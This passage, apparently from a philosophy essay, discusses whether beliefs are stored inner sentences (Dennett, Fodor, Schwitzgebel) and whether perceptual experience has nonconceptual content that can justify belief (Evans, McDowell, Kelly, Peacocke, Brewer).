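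Fodor can say that the machine has no such belief and that the designer was speaking loosely. This is consistent and agrees with Cummins. But suppose a human player has always brought her queen out early without ever considering whether she should. We might well say that she thinks she should get her queen out early, and not feel that we were speaking loosely. If Fodor is right, we would be wrong about her until she had the thought.

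### One sentence about Cleveland

In "Brain Writing and Mind Reading", another essay in *Brainstorms*, Dennett asks whether beliefs could be independent of one another, like entries in a list. He imagines a brain scientist who can read and rewrite the inner sentences of a man called Tom, and who inserts only one, "I have an older brother living in Cleveland." When a friend later asks Tom whether he has any brothers or sisters, Tom mentions the brother. The friend then asks for the brother's name. Tom may be baffled by what he has just said and take it back, or he may deny all knowledge of this brother and say that he is an only child with an older brother in Cleveland. Dennett argues that the scientist has not given Tom a new belief in either case.

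Joan Straumanis suggested another possible outcome to Dennett, in which Tom unconsciously invents a history for the brother so that the new belief can coexist with his old ones. But then he has acquired many beliefs, not just one. As Dennett says in *How Does the Brain Store Beliefs?*, a belief has to be attached to many others.

Dennett grants that this does not rule out sentences in the brain, since the scientist might succeed by inserting hundreds of them that fit together. Fodor could also say that Tom's new sentence means that he has a brother in Cleveland but isn't one of his beliefs, because it doesn't play the role of a belief in his mental life. As Dennett (1988) notes in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, Fodor separates this role, which makes a state a belief, from what gives the state its content. For Fodor, the content comes mainly from causal links between the state's symbols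 and the world, and not from what else the person believes.

Dennett thinks that content depends on the connections too. Fodor was prepared to accept that someone's entire mental life could consist of the thought that three is a prime number, which many people will find hard to imagine. The Cleveland case shows that we would not credit Tom with an isolated belief, but both philosophers can agree on that, so the case doesn't settle their dispute.

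A person can also store a sentence without believing it. In Chekhov's *Three Sisters*, a character reads aloud from a journal that Balzac was married in Berditchev. Dennett remembers the line and would answer "Berditchev" if offered a thousand dollars to say where Balzac was married, but he does not count it among his beliefs. A scientist who found the sentence in his brain would still have to find out what role it played there.

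### The intentional stance and real patterns

If a belief need not be an item in the head, something else has to make it true that a person has it. Dennett's proposal starts from how we predict behaviour. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways of predicting a chess computer's moves. From the physical stance, we use the laws of nature to trace what happens in its circuits, which would take an absurd amount of work. From the design stance, we follow its program step by step, assuming it runs as designed. From the intentional stance, we work out which move would be most rational, given the machine's goals and its information about the game. The best chess computers of 1971 were already so complex that their own designers could hardly predict them any other way.

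People take the intentional stance towards animals too. If a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, we know it will go towards the cheese, even if we have never studied mice. We suppose that it has noticed the cat and the cheese, that it wants to eat and to stay alive, and that it will do what makes sense given what it has noticed and what it wants.

The intentional stance leaves open how a system works inside. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, illustrates this with Dennett's example of a woman, Mary, and two robots, Ruth and Sally. Ruth's internal processes are just like Mary's. Sally's program produces the same behaviour as Ruth's but computes it quite differently, so Sally's delays and slips may not match Mary's. Dennett says that Sally still believes whatever Mary believes, because ascribing those beliefs to Sally predicts what she does just as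 well.

The queen example does not fit this theory neatly. On Dennett's account, we predict a system's behaviour by working out what it would be rational for it to do, and bringing the queen out early is usually a mistake. He allows for this by saying that we start with a high opinion of a system's rationality and lower it when we find flaws. But then the designer's remark is useful because we learn from it where rationality fails as a guide. Stich, who wants to keep the idea of an intentional system but drop the ideal of rationality from it, could take the example as support.

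Stich also quotes Dennett's early description of the beliefs we ascribe as "idealized fictions", which makes it sound as if nobody really believes anything. Dennett came to regret that impression. In "Real Patterns" (1991) he argued that beliefs are real in the way that patterns are real. Data contain a pattern if we can describe them more briefly than by listing them bit by bit. A string of a thousand digits that goes 010101... has a pattern, because "01, five hundred times" is enough to reproduce it. The pattern is still there if the string contains a few errors, though the description then has to list those errors.

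Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It runs on a grid of cells that are either on or off, and each cell has eight neighbours. At every step, a cell stays as it is if exactly two of its neighbours are on, is on if exactly three are, and is off otherwise. None of these rules describes movement, but an arrangement of five cells called a glider reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. Someone who knows about gliders can predict at a glance what would otherwise take hundreds of small calculations. One could even build a chess computer out of such patterns on an enormous grid, and the easiest way to predict it would be to treat it as a chess player.

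On this reading, someone who predicted everything people do from physics alone, without thinking of beliefs, would miss a pattern that is really there. One could object that false theories also predict. Ancient astronomers predicted the planets' positions fairly well by supposing that the planets moved on small circles that moved on larger ones, and there are no such circles. Dennett would say that a belief is more like a centre of gravity. Nobody expects to find a chair's centre of gravity by taking the chair apart, but claims about where it is can still be true or false. This is a good answer if people don't think of beliefs as part of the mechanism that produces behaviour. But when we say that Pia went to the shop because she believed it was open, we seem to be naming a cause, which is the idea Fodor started from.

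### Thermostats and look-up tables

Many people think the intentional stance ascribes beliefs too easily. As the London Review of Books' *Dennett's Ark* mentions, Dennett sometimes extends it to a thermostat, which would presumably believe that the room is cold and want it to be warmer. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, answers with an even sillier case. We could say of a lectern that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. We already knew the lectern would stay put, so the ascription gains us nothing. It gains us very little with a thermostat, whose behaviour anyone can predict from its design, but a great deal with people and good chess computers. Dennett is content to leave the thermostat at the bottom of this scale, and he doesn't think there is a sharp line anywhere on it.

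It is also unclear what such a simple device's beliefs would be about. Dennett and Haugeland's *Intentionality* (1987) describes a drinks machine designed to accept American quarters. Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 have the same size, weight and metal, and standard machines cannot tell them apart. If the owner moves the machine to Panama, nothing inside it changes, but the state it goes into when it accepts a coin will now mean, if it means anything, that someone has put in a quarter-balboa, and accepting an American quarter will count as a mistake. Philosophers who distinguish original from borrowed meaning conclude that the machine's content is borrowed from the people who use it, and they say the same of chess computers. Dennett denies that human minds have a special, original kind of content, so for him the drinks machine differs from us only in degree.

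In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), Ned Block objects that it matters how a system produces its behaviour. He imagines a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. Whatever someone types, the machine looks up a conversation that begins that way and prints the next line. It would talk like an intelligent person, but Block thinks it would be no more intelligent than a toaster.

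Dennett answers that nobody could build it. Even if there were only ten sensible things to say at each point, there would be 10<sup>100</sup> different conversations of a hundred remarks, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. So anything that converses sensibly must produce its answers in a more compact way, and its behaviour is good evidence that it does.

This is convincing about the machines we might meet, but less convincing as an account of what belief is. Dennett says that two systems with equivalent programs share their beliefs however differently they compute, which is why Sally believes what Mary believes. A look-up table that did everything Mary does would be an extreme version of Sally, so if one could exist, Dennett ought to say it had all of Mary's beliefs. Someone who finds that absurd must think the inner workings matter to belief, though they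 could matter without containing any sentences.

### Belief as a cluster of dispositions

Eric Schwitzgebel also thinks of belief as a pattern, but he doesn't start from rationality or prediction. In "A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief" (2002), he proposes that to believe something is to have enough of the dispositions people associate with believing it. If Pia believes that there is milk in the fridge, she is disposed to go there when she wants milk, to say that there is some, to conclude that she needn't buy any and to feel surprised if she finds none. She might still have the belief if she lacked one of these dispositions, perhaps because she always tells her flatmate that the milk has run out.

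Dennett quotes a joke Fodor made about dispositional theories. If someone paid Fodor enough, he would stand on his head whenever they said "chair" and at no other time, but he would still know what "is a chair" means. This is a problem for anyone who ties understanding a word to a single piece of behaviour. It is not much of a problem for Schwitzgebel, because his cluster of dispositions includes feelings and inferences, which a bribe would not change.

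A more serious worry is that citing a disposition explains nothing, as when a doctor in a Molière play says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-producing power. Dennett answers a similar complaint about beliefs and desires in general. If we are told that Tom is on the uptown bus because he wants to go to Macy's and believes that it is uptown, we learn more than that he has an affinity for uptown buses. We can also predict that he will get off if someone tells him that the shop has moved. But the explanation doesn't identify what in Tom's brain produces this pattern, which on Schwitzgebel's view could be a sentence, a map or something else.

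Schwitzgebel's account works best for people who have only some of the dispositions. "Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs" (2010) describes Juliet, a philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. But when a black student makes a clever remark, she is more surprised than she would otherwise be, and she takes longer to see that a black student is bright. Schwitzgebel thinks it would be misleading to say simply that she believes in equality or that she doesn't. She is in between, and we can only describe which dispositions she has. An inner list of sentences, by contrast, either contains "all races are equally intelligent" or does not. A defender of the list could say that Juliet has the belief along with some biased habits, but this gives more weight to what she says in an argument than to how she treats her students, and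 it isn't clear why it should.

The chess program falls much further short. It brings its queen out early, but it cannot give a reason for doing so, draw conclusions from it, or change its mind after losing. So Schwitzgebel's account leads to much the same conclusion as Cummins's, without requiring a stored sentence.

Dennett thinks inner sentences are a more promising account of judgements than of beliefs. Judgements occur one at a time, so the argument from productivity applies to them without raising any problem of storage. But a judgement is not always a reliable guide to what a person believes. Dennett imagines an art critic, Sam, who praises his son's bad paintings all his life, out of loyalty or because love has blinded him. Even if a scientist could read Sam's last judgement on his deathbed, and it was that he had fathered a great artist, Sam might still be deceiving himself. Dennett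 suspects that there may be no further fact about whether Sam really believed the paintings were good.

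## Can we see what we have no concepts for?

Suppose Pia is choosing paint for her kitchen and holds two red sample cards side by side. They are nearly identical, but she can see that one is slightly darker. An expert might call the shades red27 and red29. Pia has never heard of these shades and would call both cards "red". Gareth Evans, who proposed the generality constraint, thought that we are normally in Pia's situation. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) he asked whether we really understand the proposal that people have as many colour concepts as there are shades they can tell apart, and he clearly expected the answer to be no.

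Beliefs are supposed to have conceptual content, but Evans's question suggests that the content of perception is different. Philosophers have developed it into the argument from fineness of grain:

1. Pia's experience represents one card as red27 and the other as red29.
2. Pia has no concept of red27 and no concept of red29.
3. If an experience has conceptual content, nobody can have that experience without the concepts needed to specify its content.
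4. So the content of Pia's experience is at least partly nonconceptual.

It is hard to believe that Pia has a ready-made concept for each shade. Michael Pointer and Geoffrey Attridge calculated in 1998 that people can distinguish about 2.3 million colours. English has only eleven basic colour terms, according to Brent Berlin and Paul Kay's *Basic Color Terms* (1969). Decorators know many more, but even a catalogue of a thousand names would cover a tiny fraction of the colours we can see. A person can have a concept without a word for it, so these figures don't prove that Pia lacks the concepts, but it would be odd if she had two million of them and could express so few.

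Evans himself thought that information from the senses becomes conscious experience only when it feeds into a system that thinks and applies concepts, as Bermúdez and Macpherson point out in *Nonconceptual Content and the Nature of Perceptual Experience*. His example was people with blindsight, who can guess correctly about objects in part of their visual field while insisting that they see nothing there. They don't use this information when they deliberate. So for Evans, Pia needs some concepts to experience the cards at all, though not a separate concept for each shade. Bermúdez and Macpherson reply that people with blindsight probably can't use the information because they don't experience it, rather than the other way round. Like them, most philosophers who now defend nonconceptual content apply the idea directly to conscious experience.

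### "That shade"

John McDowell replied in *Mind and World* (1994) that Pia does have concepts for the two shades, of a kind Evans had overlooked. Pia can look at one of the cards and think "that shade". This is a demonstrative concept, which picks out its object or property by pointing. It is exactly as precise as her experience, because the card in front of her determines which shade she has in mind. If she turns to the other card and thinks "that shade" again, she is using the same words for a different concept. She needs no name for either shade, and she can form a concept of this kind for any shade she sees.

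He can also explain why we seem to lose detail when we form beliefs about what we see. If Pia looks at the card and concludes that it is red, Evans's followers will say that she has converted one kind of content into another. McDowell says that she has gone from a precise concept, "coloured thus", to a less precise one, RED. Bill Brewer has defended a similar view. (Both think that an experience could not justify a belief unless its content was conceptual.)

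The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that McDowell's reply only blocks an argument against his view and isn't an argument for it. Even if Pia can form a concept of every shade she sees, she might still be able to see a shade without forming a concept of it. Most people who can see a short flight of stairs could count the steps, but nobody thinks they have to count them to see them.

It is also unclear which shade the words "that shade" pick out. Imagine three cards, a, b and c, whose colours differ so slightly that Pia can't tell a from b or b from c, although she can tell a from c. If "that shade", said of card a, applies to everything she can't distinguish from a, then it applies to b. By the same rule, "that shade", said of card c, also applies to b. So b falls under two concepts that were supposed to be of different shades. Settegast (2023), in *Fineness of grain and the hylomorphism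 of experience*, replies that this is harmless, because one card can fall under several concepts and a concept can have vague boundaries. This seems right, but it means that concepts match shades less exactly than McDowell suggested.

### Remembering a shade

One of McDowell's conditions on demonstrative concepts has caused him more trouble. He and Brewer require that Pia be able to recognise the shade after she has stopped looking at it, if only for a short time. If she could think of the shade only while staring at it, her supposed thought would be too close to the thing it was about. Wittgenstein imagined someone who says "I know how tall I am" and lays his hand on top of his head to prove it. McDowell and Brewer think that a demonstrative thought would be similarly empty if it could never outlast the sample. Suppose Pia remembers the colour of a rose and wants her walls painted "that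 shade". She has the shade itself in mind, not just a description such as "the colour of the rose I saw on Tuesday".

Kelly (2001), in *Demonstrative Concepts and Experience*, calls this the re-identification condition and argues that it defeats McDowell's own view. He imagines a viewer who looks at two cards in similar greens and consistently and correctly says that the colours are different. An experimenter then shows the viewer one of the two cards ten times, asking each time whether it is the colour that was on the left before. The viewer says yes five times and no five times. By McDowell's standard, the viewer has no concept of the shade. But the viewer saw the difference, so the experience distinguished shades for which the viewer had no demonstrative concepts.

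Something like this happens in paint shops when you compare two cards, decide that one is better for the room, then drop them both and can't remember which was which. But Kelly's argument doesn't require the case to be common, or even real, because McDowell says that experience *must* be conceptual, and seeing a shade doesn't seem to guarantee any particular ability to remember it. However short an interval we choose, we can imagine someone whose memory for exact shades doesn't last that long. Even if everybody's memory turned out to be good enough, that would be a fact about human memory and not about what experience is.

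Psychological evidence suggests that our memory for shades is worse than our ability to tell them apart. Diana Raffman drew on it for this purpose in "On the Persistence of Phenomenology" (1995). Halsey and Chapanis found in 1951 that observers could reliably identify only about a dozen colours of the spectrum when shown them singly, whereas people can distinguish well over a hundred side by side. But McDowell only needs Pia to recognise a shade she saw a moment ago, which is easier than identifying it from a set she has learned. So the figures show that memory is coarser than discrimination, but not that it fails over the very short intervals McDowell had in mind.

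Kelly considers several replies McDowell could make, and admits that he isn't sure how to answer one of them. Perhaps the person in the experiment has a single experience of *that difference* between the two greens, rather than a separate experience of each. A demonstrative concept would then fit the experience, though it would be a concept of a difference and not of a shade. Kelly suspects he could rerun his argument with pairs of differences that people can perceive but not remember. It is also hard to see how Pia could be aware of this particular difference without being aware of how each card looks.

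A simpler solution is to drop the condition. Philippe Chuard examined several versions of it and argued that none is necessary for having a demonstrative concept, and Brewer later considered revising it. Kelly himself finds McDowell's reasons for it unpersuasive. While Pia is looking at the card, she can think that this shade is darker than one kind of apple and lighter than red wine. She can combine the concept with others, as the generality constraint requires, and it isn't obvious why she should also have to remember the shade.

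But Kelly has a different reason for keeping the condition. He describes a man who can tell a triangle from a square when he sees them together. The man then sees the triangle by itself ten times, but says it is the shape that was on the left only five times. Kelly thinks we would have to conclude that the man does not know what "that shape" is, even while he points at it.

Our judgment about the man may depend too much on the example being a triangle. We expect anyone who can see a triangle to remember it for a few seconds, so we suspect something has gone wrong with his understanding. Nobody would suspect this of Pia if she mixed up two almost identical reds. Suppose she looks at a card and thinks, "That shade is too dark for a small kitchen, so I won't buy it." Her thought can be true or false, and she has drawn a sensible conclusion from it. Even if she forgets the exact shade a minute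 later, it seems odd to say she never had the thought.

Settegast reaches the same conclusion by distinguishing two senses of "ability". Someone who has never managed to dunk a basketball may still have the ability in the weak sense that it isn't impossible for him. He has it in the strong sense only when he can do it reliably. Concepts normally involve reliable abilities, but people acquire these through practice, so there must be a first use that doesn't yet depend on one. Settegast thinks a demonstrative concept can remain at this stage. If Pia sees the shade again tomorrow, she can form the concept again, even if she has to work out from its place on the sample board that it is the same shade.

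So the conceptualist, who holds that the content of experience is conceptual, can probably do without re-identification. But McDowell introduced that condition to show that Pia has a real concept and isn't just looking at a colour. If the concept can last exactly as long as she looks, the conceptualist needs another way to distinguish having the concept from just looking.

### Seeing comes before pointing

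*Nonconceptual Content and the "Space of Reasons"* (Heck 2000) objects to McDowell's order of explanation. Pia can think "that shade" because she sees the shade. If her experience explains how she gets the concept, she can't need the concept to have the experience. Joseph Levine makes the same argument about pointing. Someone who thinks "that colour" before seeing the colour doesn't know what they are pointing to. If they have already seen it, the pointing can't have given the experience its content.

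Brewer replies that this mistakes the kind of explanation involved. On his view, experiencing the shade just *is* having in mind a content that includes the concept "that shade". If the experience caused Pia to acquire the concept, it would have to come first. But neither comes before the other, just as a glass doesn't first contain water and then, as a result, H₂O.

This makes the view consistent but gives us no reason to believe it. The view also seems to conflict with how pointing normally works. To think "that shade", Pia has to pick out the card from everything else she can see, which seems to require attending to it. *Attention and demonstratives* draws on work by Levine and by Zenon Pylyshyn, Fodor's co-author on connectionism, to argue that an early stage of vision picks out and tracks objects without using concepts. If that is right, the "that" in Pia's thought depends on something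 nonconceptual. A conceptualist could answer that these early stages are processes in Pia's brain rather than experiences she has, so no view requires them to involve concepts.

Heck also raised a problem about inaccurate experiences. Suppose Pia hallucinates a shade that she has never seen and that nothing has. She seems to see an exact shade, but there is no sample for "that shade" to pick out. The conceptualist could reply that a shade is a property, and that a property can exist even if nothing has it. They would then have to explain how Pia can think of this particular shade when there is no card to settle which one she means. The obvious answer is that her experience settles it, but that brings back the original objection.

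Settegast's answer is more radical: he grants that experience is more detailed than our concepts but denies that the detail is part of the experience's *content*. He calls his view hylomorphic, from the Greek words for matter and form. On this view, the concepts Pia uses in seeing are the matter, or content, of her experience, and its sensory character is the form in which she receives them. When people look at the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, the lines look the same whichever animal they see, but the content changes. Similarly, two people could have the same sensory experience of a colour while one sees it as "this green" and the other as "this olive".

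On this view, the argument from fineness of grain wrongly assumes that because Pia's two cards look different, her experience must represent one as red27 and the other as red29. She may see both simply as red. If she then thinks "this red, not that one", she divides up what she sees in a new way, and her experience gains a more precise content that it didn't have before. Settegast answers Heck in the same way. The concept needs a sensory appearance to apply to, but this appearance has no content until she applies some concept to it.

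The trouble with this answer is that appearances can apparently be wrong. Suppose a tinted lamp makes the red27 card look exactly like red29. Pia then sees the card's colour inaccurately, and this seems true even if she thinks of it only as red. If so, the exact shade is part of how her experience represents the card, which is all that "content" means. Settegast can insist that there is no mistake until Pia applies a more precise concept. But the look of the card could also guide her behaviour, for instance by making her reach for the wrong tin when she wants a match. Her experience would then involve a sensory appearance that varies with the colours of things, can mislead her and doesn't depend on her having concepts for those colours. That sounds very like what Evans's followers wanted nonconceptual content to be.

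### Waterfalls, sunlit walls and learning to see blue

Tim Crane argued in 1988 that the content of one visual illusion isn't conceptual. If you stare at a waterfall for a minute and then look at the rock beside it, the rock seems to drift upwards, yet it also seems to stay where it is. Crane concluded that your experience represents the rock as both moving and not moving. He argued that no conceptual content could be contradictory in this way, because nobody can have a belief with a contradictory content.

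The philosopher D. H. Mellor disputed this in the same year, and others have since done so too. The best objection seems to be that we can easily state the contradiction with ordinary concepts, by saying that the rock is moving and not moving. We may be unable to believe this, but that is a limit on belief rather than on the concepts. A mathematician can suppose something contradictory in order to refute it, and suppositions have conceptual content if anything does. There might also be two conflicting experiences rather than one with a contradictory content, just as a person can hold two conflicting beliefs without noticing the conflict.

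Kelly (2001), in *The Non-conceptual Content of Perceptual Experience*, thinks the debate has concentrated too much on fineness of grain. His own argument starts from a wall that is partly in sunlight. We see that the whole wall is the same colour, but the sunlit and shaded parts look different. Kelly calls this the situation dependence of perception. If someone points to each part in turn and thinks "that colour", she picks out the same colour both times, so her demonstrative concept doesn't capture the difference in how the parts look. Similarly, the same shade of blue looks different on a woollen carpet and on a shiny steel ball.

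Christopher Peacocke agrees with Kelly that perception has nonconceptual content, but thinks this argument fails. Pia has concepts of light as well as colour, so she can think "that colour, in bright light" of one part and "that colour, in shade" of the other. Kelly could reply that the light on a wall varies as finely as colours do, and that few people have a concept for each level of brightness. But Pia could also think "lit like that", and the argument then becomes another version of the one about shades.

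The argument from learning is harder for conceptualists to answer. Children presumably learn the concept BLUE by seeing blue things. If they needed the concept to see things as blue, they would have to possess it before they could learn it. Adina Roskies argues that without nonconceptual content, concepts like BLUE would have to be innate. McDowell doesn't want to say that. Fodor was willing to accept that a great many concepts are innate, so this wouldn't have troubled him, but most philosophers are reluctant to.

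Settegast replies that a person can acquire a concept and an experience with the corresponding content at the same moment. A woman who sees everything on a sample board as blue might begin to separate "this blue" from the rest. Her experience changes as she forms the new concept, so she hasn't copied the concept from an experience that already had it as its content. Settegast compares this to the way a wine expert comes to taste distinctions that others miss. It is a plausible description of how people refine the concepts they have, but it is less helpful with a child's earliest concepts. The woman divides a concept she already has, BLUE, while a child forming a first concept has none to divide. If that first concept comes from sensory appearances that have no content, we need to know how they guide the child towards BLUE rather than some other way of grouping things.

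### Does lacking the concept show anything about content?

Suppose Evans was right, and Pia can see red27 without having a concept of it. Alex Byrne and Jeff Speaks, among others, argue that this would support only the state view, on which she doesn't need the concept to see the shade. It wouldn't show that her experience has a different kind of content from a belief.

Suppose that Tom, a colour scientist, has a concept of red27 and believes that the card is that shade. On Russell's view of propositions, his belief and Pia's experience could both have the content <card, red27>, although only Tom needs the concept. Byrne and Speaks see an advantage in this, because it allows people to believe exactly what they see. If Tom looks at the card and trusts his eyes, it is natural to say that he comes to believe exactly what his experience represented.

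This brings back Bermúdez's question of why only the belief should require the concept. He thinks it is more natural to explain this by a difference in content than by the role of beliefs in our mental lives or the distinctive feel of experiences. He thinks that appealing to roles just restates the question, since we still don't know why one role requires concepts and the other doesn't. Appealing to feel doesn't help either, because it's unclear why a state that feels like something should need fewer concepts.

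But there may be another explanation. A photograph and a caption can both inform someone that a cup is red, but only the caption requires them to know English. We explain this by how the caption encodes the information, not by supposing that the information is of a different kind. Beliefs might likewise require concepts because of their format, or because they must be ready for use in inference. This would give the state view the explanation Bermúdez asks for, provided that a difference in format or structure isn't already a difference in content.

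Josefa Toribio denies that state and content can be kept apart. Her "State Versus Content" (2008) starts from the principle that a description of someone's mental state should be faithful to how that person takes the world to be. How Pia takes the world to be depends on what she is able to do, so if she lacks a concept of red27, a description that uses this concept isn't faithful to her. The premise about Pia's abilities therefore leads to a conclusion about her content. Someone who thinks of contents as sets of possible worlds, as Stalnaker does, will reject the principle, because sets of worlds aren't meant to capture how a person thinks of things. Toribio's argument is therefore effective only against those who already want content to be fine-grained enough to capture this. Laura Duhau has also defended the distinction against arguments of this kind.

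Toribio, in *Compositionality, Iconicity, and Perceptual Nonconceptualism*, adds the argument that the structure of perceptual states can be evidence about their content. Philosophers who disagree about much else, including Fodor and Evans's followers, already reason from structure to content when they say that thoughts have conceptual content because thoughts have parts that recombine. They do so because they want content to explain what people do, and the structure of people's states affects what they do. It would be unfair to accept this reasoning about thoughts and then call it a confusion when applied to perception. If experiments showed that perceptual states lack recombinable parts, that would be evidence that they have another kind of content.

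This is a fair point about consistency, though a defender of the state view could respond by being more careful about thoughts as well. Whether the structure of a state affects its content depends partly on what we want the notion of content for. The card and its shade may be enough to say when an experience is accurate, but to explain why Tom can infer things that Pia can't, we need to know how each of them represents the shade. Sanhueza Rodríguez (2021), in *Nonconceptualism and content independence*, defends the state view partly because it lets us say, without relying on the notion of perceptual content, that perception doesn't depend on concepts.

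Another problem with asking which concepts a person has is that an experience might require certain concepts even though they play no part in it. *Concept Possession Isn't Good Enough* compares this to opening a bank account in Germany, which requires an address. From that requirement we learn very little about what a bank account is, and nothing about how much money is in it. Michael Tye's theory of consciousness may be an example. He holds that experiences have nonconceptual content but must be ready to influence our beliefs, which could mean that a person needs the concepts used in those beliefs. It would be better to ask whether Pia has to *use* a concept of the shade to see it.

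Even if "that shade" is a real concept and Pia can form it whenever she looks at a card, McDowell still has to show that she cannot see the card without using it. The facts about colour vision and memory don't suggest this. He believes it because he thinks her experience could not otherwise justify her in believing anything about the card.

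## Can an experience justify a belief if its content is not conceptual?

Suppose a tin of paint falls on Pia's head and the blow makes her believe that her kitchen wall is blue. The blow explains her belief but gives her no reason for it. If she believes it because she can see the wall, she has a reason. McDowell thinks that her experience of the wall can give her this reason only if its content is conceptual.

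### The Myth of the Given

The worry comes from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who in 1956 attacked what he called the Myth of the Given, the idea that our knowledge rests on something we receive through the senses without using any concepts. A bare sensation of blue that represents nothing could cause Pia to believe that the wall is blue, but it can't be true or false, so it can't agree or conflict with anything she believes. It seems no better a reason than the blow from the tin. McDowell says such an impact could at most excuse her for believing this. Likewise, if someone pushes Tom into a vase, we don't blame him for breaking it, but we don't say he had a good reason to.

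Donald Davidson concluded that only beliefs can justify beliefs, and that a belief is justified by how well it fits with the person's other beliefs. McDowell complains that this would leave our thinking as "a frictionless spinning in a void". Fairy stories are coherent too, as Byrne points out in *Spin Control* (1996). Davidson answered that our beliefs must be mostly true, because nobody can interpret a person as having beliefs without taking most of them to be true. But on his view, a brain in a vat that gets all its experiences from a computer also has mostly true beliefs, because they are about the computer's electronic states and not about walls and kitchens. McDowell finds this more dizzying than reassuring, since it suggests that we hardly know what our own beliefs are about.

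### From reasons to concepts

McDowell wanted experience to come from outside our thinking, as the Given does, but also to give us reasons. His argument in *Mind and World* goes roughly as follows:

1. Experiences give us reasons for our beliefs about the world.
2. A state gives us a reason for a belief only if it stands in a rational relation to that belief, for example by implying it or making it probable.
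3. Only states with conceptual content can stand in rational relations.
4. So experiences have conceptual content.

By this standard, Evans's view is a version of the Myth, because Evans held that experience is nonconceptual and still gives us reasons.

The comparison with bare sensations seems unfair, however, because they represent nothing, while the experiences Evans had in mind represent the world. If Pia's experience represents a tile as square, it is accurate only if the tile is square, and her belief that the tile is square is true only on the same condition. Byrne points out that this should satisfy Davidson, who objected that sensations have no content and so can't bear any logical relation to a belief. McDowell needs a further argument that only conceptual content can support a belief.

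Heck argues that at least one version of Evans's view survives McDowell's attack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Heck, among others, the reply that a content that doesn't consist of concepts can still be consistent with another content, or make it more probable. This is surely right, but such a relation isn't enough to give anyone a reason for a belief. Suppose nine out of ten rose leaves with a certain pattern of black spots have a fungus. If Pia sees a leaf with that pattern, the content of her experience makes it 90% likely that the leaf has the fungus. But if she knows nothing about roses, her experience gives her no reason to believe that it does, and if she believed it anyway, we would think she was guessing.

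### Seeing that a tile is square

For some concepts, Christopher Peacocke can explain why the thinker isn't in this position. In *Does Perception have a Nonconceptual Content?* (2001), he uses Ernst Mach's example of a shape that can look either like a square or like a regular diamond. When a tile looks like a diamond, we see it as symmetrical about its diagonals. When it looks like a square, we see it as symmetrical about the lines that join the midpoints of its opposite sides. A square has both kinds of symmetry, but one usually stands out. Pia can see the tile in either way without having the concept of symmetry.

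Suppose she sees the tile in the second way and judges that it is square. The nonconceptual content of her experience presents the tile as having four straight sides, right angles and that symmetry, while her judgement uses the concept SQUARE. Peacocke connects the two by claiming that to have this concept, a person must be willing to judge that something is square when it looks that way to them and they have no reason to distrust their eyes. So nobody with this concept could be as ignorant of what these experiences indicate as Pia is about the rose leaf.

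But a concept could come with a bad rule. Suppose the concept GLOD is true only of gold, but people must be willing to apply it to anything shiny and yellow in order to have it. Their willingness wouldn't make it rational to call a brass doorknob glod. Peacocke therefore also requires that the judgement be true whenever the experience is accurate. SQUARE meets this condition, since anything that really has the shape the tile appears to have is square. Pia doesn't need to be able to prove this, just as people can infer that the cup is red from the fact that the cup is red and the plate is white without a theory of what "and" means.

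Peacocke's account covers only concepts closely tied to how things look, so it doesn't explain how anyone knows that a leaf has a fungus. This doesn't seem to be a serious problem, because once experience has justified Pia in believing that the leaf has black spots, she can use other beliefs to infer that it has a fungus. Alan Millar had already argued in 1991 that an experience can justify a belief even if something other than concepts distinguishes its content from the contents of other experiences.

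### "Because it looks that way"

McDowell objects that Peacocke has cut the link between the reasons a person has and the reasons she can give. He thinks a rational person must be able to say, at least minimally, what her reasons are and to examine whether they are good. He argues that if she can do that, her reasons must be conceptual.

If we ask Pia why she thinks the tile is square, she will probably say "Because it looks square." Byrne argues that this doesn't help McDowell. Her answer expresses a belief about her experience, and that belief has conceptual content, but it doesn't follow that the experience does too, or that she needs the concept SQUARE to have the experience. She needs the concept to judge that the tile is square, and so to have a reason for that judgement. But she might have had the same experience as a baby, before she could make the judgement.

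Peacocke adds that Pia can say "It looks *that way*" and ask herself whether that is a good reason to think it is square. The words "that way" express a demonstrative concept, which she uses to refer to a nonconceptual way of seeing a shape. That way of seeing doesn't become conceptual just because she uses a concept to think about it.

Brewer raised a subtler objection in *Perception and Reason* (1999). He thinks that Pia must recognise her reason *as* a reason. If her experience has conceptual content, she understands this content just by having the experience. If it doesn't, Brewer thinks she would have to reason about her own mental state:

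1. I am in a state of type F.
2. Any state of type F is a reason to believe that the tile is square.
3. So I have a reason to believe that the tile is square.

The description that replaces "F" would be very complicated, and nobody reasons like this when they look at tiles. Peacocke agrees that his view would be hopeless if it required this, but says that Pia can think about the tile rather than her mind. She asks whether something's looking that way would be a reason to think it is square, and she answers by using her ordinary ability to judge shapes.

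Brewer argued in 2005 that replies like this still don't explain how Pia appreciates her reason, unless they fall back on foundationalism, the view that some beliefs rest on a basis that needs no further support. He thinks conceptual content explains it straightforwardly, because nobody can grasp such a content without grasping how it supports other contents. This is plausible when Pia sees that a card is "coloured thus" and concludes only that it is coloured thus, because there is hardly anything to appreciate. But McDowell also wants her to be able to conclude that it is red, and she can't work out from the demonstrative concept alone that this shade is a shade of red. She has to be willing to call things red when they look like this. Peacocke seems to rely on the same willingness, so if it is unclear how it makes her judgement rational, that is a problem for Brewer and McDowell too.

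### Dogs, bees and a sergeant in Mosul

Brewer's requirement looks too strong when applied to infants and animals. Conceptual capacities, in McDowell's sense, belong only to self-conscious creatures that can revise their thinking in the light of reasons. A dog presumably can't do this, so it would never experience a wall as being a certain distance away in exactly the sense that an adult human does. McDowell accepts this. He insists that animals perceive and are not mere machines, but thinks they have only "proto-subjectivity", something analogous to our experience. Peacocke finds this very hard to believe, especially since human perception depends on brain structures similar in important ways to those of other higher animals.

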